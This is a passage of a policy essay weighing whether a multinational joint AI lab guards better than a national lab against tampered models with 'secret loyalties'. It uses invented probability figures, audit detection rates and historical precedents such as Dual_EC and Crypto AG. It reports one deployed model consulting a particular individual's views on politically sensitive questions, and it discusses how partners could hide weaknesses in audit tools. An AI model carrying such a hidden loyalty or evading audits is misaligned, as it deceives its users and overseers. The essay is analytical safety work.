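Few people at a national lab have a reason to look for tampering that helps their own government or leaders. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security rules and influence internal reviews. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* reports that one deployed frontier model consistently consulted a particular individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. In a joint lab, staff from other countries would have strong reason to object to that, and the records and votes described above would let them do so. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises labs to restrict even executives' access to the training process. Rival owners would enforce that rule more willingly than an executive's own subordinates would.

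A joint lab has more potential attackers than a national lab, and they have more legitimate access. To use invented figures, suppose a national lab has a 5 per cent chance that someone tries to tamper with a model, and catches 20 per cent of attempts. It then has a 4 per cent chance of releasing a tampered model. If a joint lab has nine members, each with the same 5 per cent chance of trying, the chance of at least one attempt is 37 per cent. The joint lab would have to catch 89 per cent of attempts to do as well as the national lab. That is far above the 58 per cent that the best tool in *AuditBench* achieved overall, and slightly above its 87 per cent on the easiest models. The joint lab would therefore depend heavily on its records, approvals and repeated training to prevent attempts or expose them.

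The precedents also give reasons to doubt that suspicious partners will check one another well. Experts from several countries could have objected to Dual_EC, and some people did raise concerns, but the standard passed because the agency behind it had unmatched expertise. Crypto AG was itself a partnership between two governments to deceive the rest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that rivals who build verification tools together could hide weaknesses in the tools and then pretend to comply. A member could also falsely claim that an audit had found a backdoor in order to delay a model or embarrass a rival.

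One of the best checks against a secret loyalty is for a government to have models from different companies review one another's work, since they are unlikely to share the same loyalty. If the members of a joint lab had agreed to ban all other frontier development, as Forethought proposes, they would have no equally capable outside model to review theirs. They could train two models separately, with different staff and data, but that would roughly double the cost.

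Whether the joint lab is safer depends partly on what a country would use instead. The United States could build its own model, and would probably face less risk of foreign tampering if it did. Portugal or New Zealand would more likely buy access to someone else's model, which would put them in much the same position as Crypto AG's customers. For them, even a modest right to see the training records and send auditors would be an improvement, provided they had staff who could make use of it.
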